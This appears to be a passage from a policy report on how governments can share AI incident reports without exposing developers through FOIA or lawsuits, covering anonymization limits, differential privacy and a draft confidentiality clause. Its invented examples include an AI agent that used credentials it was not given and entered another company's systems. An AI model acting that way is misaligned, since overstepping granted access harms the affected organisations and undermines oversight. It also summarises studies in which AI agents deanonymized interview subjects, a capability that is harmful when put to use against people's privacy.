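*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined interviews that Anthropic had published with some details redacted. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work. An AI agent with web search linked six of these to specific publications, in about four minutes and for less than $0.50 per interview. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had not meant the redaction to protect privacy, so more careful editing might have made the interviews harder to identify.

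In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested more thorough editing on synthetic interviews based on real people. They masked names and similar identifiers in a sample of interviews whose subjects AI models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but a government cannot put false details in a safety warning.

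Both studies concern individuals, and an AI developer may be easier to identify. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that a small number of leading labs hold much of the most important security knowledge. A journalist trying to identify the developer in an incident would therefore start with only a few candidates.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes that insurers collect data on AI incidents, calls anonymising and aggregating the data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be true for insurers, who could pool claims from many businesses that use AI, but it is less plausible for reports from half a dozen developers.

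The developer described in a fact sheet can also become easier to identify after the Office has sent the sheet. Li expects more interviews to become identifiable as scientists publish more papers. Likewise, a fact sheet that identifies nobody in March may identify the developer in June, when the company whose systems the agent entered files its lawsuit.

### Coded fields and statistics

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing narrative text in standard reports with categories, each broad enough to contain several reports. The recipient then gets only codes, with no account that someone could match to a news story. But a rare combination of codes can still identify a developer.

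Suppose six developers file 60 reports in a year. These numbers are invented.

| Fields the reader can see | Matching reports | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The system was an AI agent | 24 | 6 |
| It also used credentials it was not given | 8 | 4 |
| It did so in a hospital | 3 | 2 |
| It did so in March | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who knows which developer had an agent working in hospitals that March can tell whom the row describes and learn what else it contains, such as that the developer took nine weeks to respond.

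The Office could use broader categories, replacing "hospital" with "essential services" and "March" with "first half of the year". If five reports from three developers then match, a reader can no longer tell which developer filed which report. But a hospital's security team also can't tell that hospitals were affected, and an analyst can't tell whether the trouble began after a software update in March.

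If the recipient needs only totals, the Office could add random noise to them using differential privacy, which limits how much a statistic reveals about any one record. A number called epsilon (ε) sets that limit. Adding or removing one report changes a total by 1, so the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2, and the noise exceeds 2 in either direction about 37% of the time. Any given result is at most e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65, times as likely with the March hospital report in the data as without it, so the recipient learns little about whether that incident happened.

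An error of 2 hardly matters in a total of 24, but it makes a total of 1 meaningless. The noise also protects only a single report, not everything a developer has filed. If one developer filed 10 of the 24 agent reports, hiding all 10 equally well would take ten times as much noise, which would make the total of 24 meaningless too.

Another common safeguard is to leave small categories out of published totals, but a company could exploit it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file crafted reports and combine them with published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. For example, if an institute published only categories with at least five reports, a company could file four invented ones and see whether the category appeared, which would mean someone else had also filed a report. The company would risk a penalty for false reporting, but the institute might not notice.

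Statistics are useful for following trends, but they are poor at warning of new faults. A new fault is rare at first, and the methods that protect confidentiality in statistics are designed to hide rare cases.

### Reading without copying

CAISI's staff could read the causal analysis in Brussels without taking a copy, as American investigators did with evidence from the Colombian crash. Some financial firms have insisted on similar terms for examiners from the SEC, the US securities regulator, according to *Testimony of POGO's Angela Canterbury Before the House Committee on Financial Services*.

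This protects against FOIA requests even if CAISI has a right to see the document. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency's right to see a private research group's data did not by itself make the data agency records. The protection is less certain if officials view a document remotely, since an official who prints or downloads a page has obtained a copy.

If a CAISI researcher writes down what the analysis contained, the notes could still be disclosed, because they are usually a US record and FOIA protects the facts in them less well than the recommendations. An oral briefing has the same problem once someone summarises it in an email, and officials may have to document a meeting that leads to a decision. A plaintiff could also subpoena the researcher to testify, although the department could resist.

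To make up for the missing logs, the Office could let CAISI's researchers run their tests of other models on computers in Brussels and take home only the results. An oral briefing is faster, and Gekker and colleagues think speed matters because a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months. But people misremember technical details, and colleagues who missed the briefing have no written record to check.

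### A clause to protect reports from abroad

A legislature could instead protect reports that arrive from other governments, as Congress has done for the SEC and, for up to two years, for foreign air accident investigations. A clause for AI incident reports in the United States might have these terms:

1. A federal agency may refuse to release an AI incident report that a foreign government or an international organisation gave it voluntarily and in confidence. The sender's own assessment of the incident counts as part of the report.
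2. The protection follows any copy to other federal agencies. It does not cover the recipient's own conclusions or a document that the United States first sent abroad.
3. The sender must identify the passages that need protection, cite the law that keeps them confidential, and confirm that it is withholding them at home.
4. In a civil lawsuit, a court may order an agency to produce a protected passage only if the party has a substantial need for it and cannot get equivalent evidence from the developer.
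5. Protection lasts two years, or until the sender publishes the passage. The sender may renew it once for a weakness that attackers can still exploit.
6. The agency may not use the clause to withhold information from Congress, to deny evidence to a criminal defendant or to delay a warning of urgent public danger.
7. The agency may not use the clause to hide its own mistakes.

#### Senders and certification

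The first two terms protect a kind of document no matter which federal agency holds it, while the SEC's statute protects only the SEC. The second term also stops an agency from sending an embarrassing document abroad and then claiming protection for the copy that comes back. A British version should state whether a US state such as California counts as a foreign government, because the current law is unclear.

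To certify a report under the third term, the sender must consider whether it needs secrecy at all. Similarly, before the FDA sends companies' confidential information abroad, the foreign agency must promise secrecy and state in writing its authority to protect the information, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015). For some sensitive drug information, the U.S. Code also requires the FDA's commissioner to certify that the foreign government has shown it can protect trade secrets. An AI law could adopt both rules for reports that CAISI sends abroad.

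Certifying a long report takes time, so a sender with an urgent warning could have 30 days to complete the paperwork, with temporary protection until then.

#### Courts

The hardest choice is whether the clause should bind courts. The FDA's protection for foreign drug information gives way to any US court order. In practice, a similar clause would block a journalist's records request, but a plaintiff could still get the information through a court order.

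Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, described the same gap to Congress in *Legislative Proposals to Address Concerns Over the SEC's New Confidentiality Provision*. She thought litigants should seek information from the regulated company instead of subpoenaing the agency, because the company can best explain what is sensitive. The fourth term follows that reasoning but lets a judge order disclosure when the company cannot supply the evidence.

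#### Time limits and exceptions

The clause sets a fixed period of two years, whereas each of the FDA's written agreements with foreign governments can set its own period. Other exemptions would still apply after the two years ended.

The FDA's rules on sharing information with foreign governments offer a partial model for disclosure when danger is urgent. The agency's agreements must require the foreign government to keep the information secret until the drug's sponsor permits disclosure or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency. AI incidents have no equivalent declaration, so an agreement on sharing incident information would have to name an official who can decide that a danger is urgent enough for a public warning. The warning should include only what people need to protect themselves.

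An American clause would also have to cite FOIA's Exemption 3. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) raises the possibility that a court would accept a later statute without the citation, because one Congress cannot bind the next, but a drafter has no reason to risk omitting it.

### How section 929I became too broad

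Critics of such clauses can point to section 929I of the Dodd-Frank Act, the July 2010 law that reformed American financial regulation. It let the SEC refuse to disclose records obtained from firms it examined if it used them for "surveillance, risk assessments, or other regulatory and oversight activities", and the last of these categories could cover almost anything the SEC does.

Schapiro said some firms had delayed handing over information because they feared the SEC could not protect it. FOIA has an exemption for examinations of "financial institutions", but the courts had not decided whether that term covered every kind of firm the SEC examined, such as credit rating agencies.

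Canterbury, policy director of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Congress that section 929I could hide the SEC's failures. Fox Business had sued for records on how the SEC handled warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a huge investment fraud. The SEC's lawyers told the judge's clerk that the section could give them another reason to withhold the records.

Canterbury's other example was Gary Aguirre, an SEC lawyer who lost his job after complaining that superiors had blocked part of an insider trading investigation. Aguirre obtained SEC records through a FOIA lawsuit and used them to press for the case to be reopened. The SEC later reached a $28 million settlement. Aguirre believed that section 929I would probably have kept the records secret.

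In September 2010 the SEC issued guidance that barred staff from using the section to protect the agency or its employees. The agency also promised to produce documents in other people's lawsuits if a party showed a "substantial need" that outweighed the firm's interest in confidentiality. Congress repealed the secrecy provisions anyway, and the repeal became law on October 5, less than three months after Dodd-Frank.

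The replacement, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 111–257* (2010), was much narrower. It made clear that every firm the SEC regulates under its main statute counts as a financial institution for the existing FOIA exemption. That removed the doubt about records requests but gave the SEC no new protection from subpoenas. The broad protection had lasted only weeks, but Congress kept the SEC's narrow provision on records from foreign regulators, which is in the same section of the U.S. Code as one of the provisions Congress replaced. This is a single episode, at a time of public anger over the SEC's failure to stop Stanford and Bernard Madoff, but it suggests that careful limits can help a confidentiality clause last.

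One of Canterbury's arguments is that the SEC may not have needed to offer secrecy in return for information, because it could subpoena a reluctant American firm. That argument is weaker for reports from abroad, because CAISI cannot subpoena the AI Office, which can withhold its report.

The risk of a cover-up remains. If the Office's assessment recorded that CAISI had ignored an earlier warning about the same agent, CAISI would have a reason to call that passage a foreign confidence. The seventh term forbids this, but the term would have little effect unless a judge could read the passage in private to check the claim.

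### Laws and bills in 2025 and 2026

No AI or cyber incident law from these two years appears to protect a report specifically because a foreign government sent it. The exemptions in California's and New York's AI laws apply only to each state's own records law, and the EU's 2026 amendments did not change Article 78. A less prominent bill may contain such a clause, but no government has announced one for AI incidents.

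The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would be an obvious place to add a FOIA exemption for information from foreign governments, since it already exempts information that companies share. A stopgap keeps the law's protections in force only until December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law's liability protections through 2035. Unless Congress also changed the law's definitions, an extended law would still not cover the AI Office's documents.

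### The hypothetical case under both remedies

In the first scenario, the AI Office sends both institutes only the fact sheet, lets their researchers read the causal analysis in Brussels, and withholds its own assessment. In the second scenario, Congress has adopted the seven-part clause, and the Office sends CAISI all three documents and certifies the causal analysis and the assessment.

| Route of exposure | The Office sends less | The United States adopts the clause |
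|---|---|---|
| The journalist's request to CAISI | Yields the fact sheet and perhaps some facts from researchers' notes | Yields the fact sheet; CAISI can refuse the rest for two years |
| The plaintiff's subpoena to CAISI | Could reach the notes or a researcher's testimony | Succeeds only if the plaintiff shows substantial need and the developer cannot supply the evidence |
| The plaintiff's demand to the developer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
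| Onward sharing by CAISI | Limited to the fact sheet, notes and what people remember | Protected in other federal agencies, but not in the hands of contractors or foreign governments |

The Office would do better to remove the method of entry and the unfixed weaknesses from the fact sheet. Removing the developer's name would achieve little, because the lawsuit has already made it public.

The UK institute needs the new clause less, because British law already exempts information received in confidence from abroad from disclosure. A British version would mainly suspend the public interest test for two years. The suspension would help most with the Office's assessment, which British law protects less reliably once the investigation ends.

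Neither remedy stops the plaintiff from getting the causal analysis from the developer. Only a rule that protected the developer's own copy could prevent this, but it would deprive the injured company of evidence it may need to prove its case.

In the second version, an unclassified assessment would become the most exposed document after two years. The Office would know that date before sending anything, so if it expected its investigation to last longer than that, it could keep the assessment in Brussels and send only the causal analysis.
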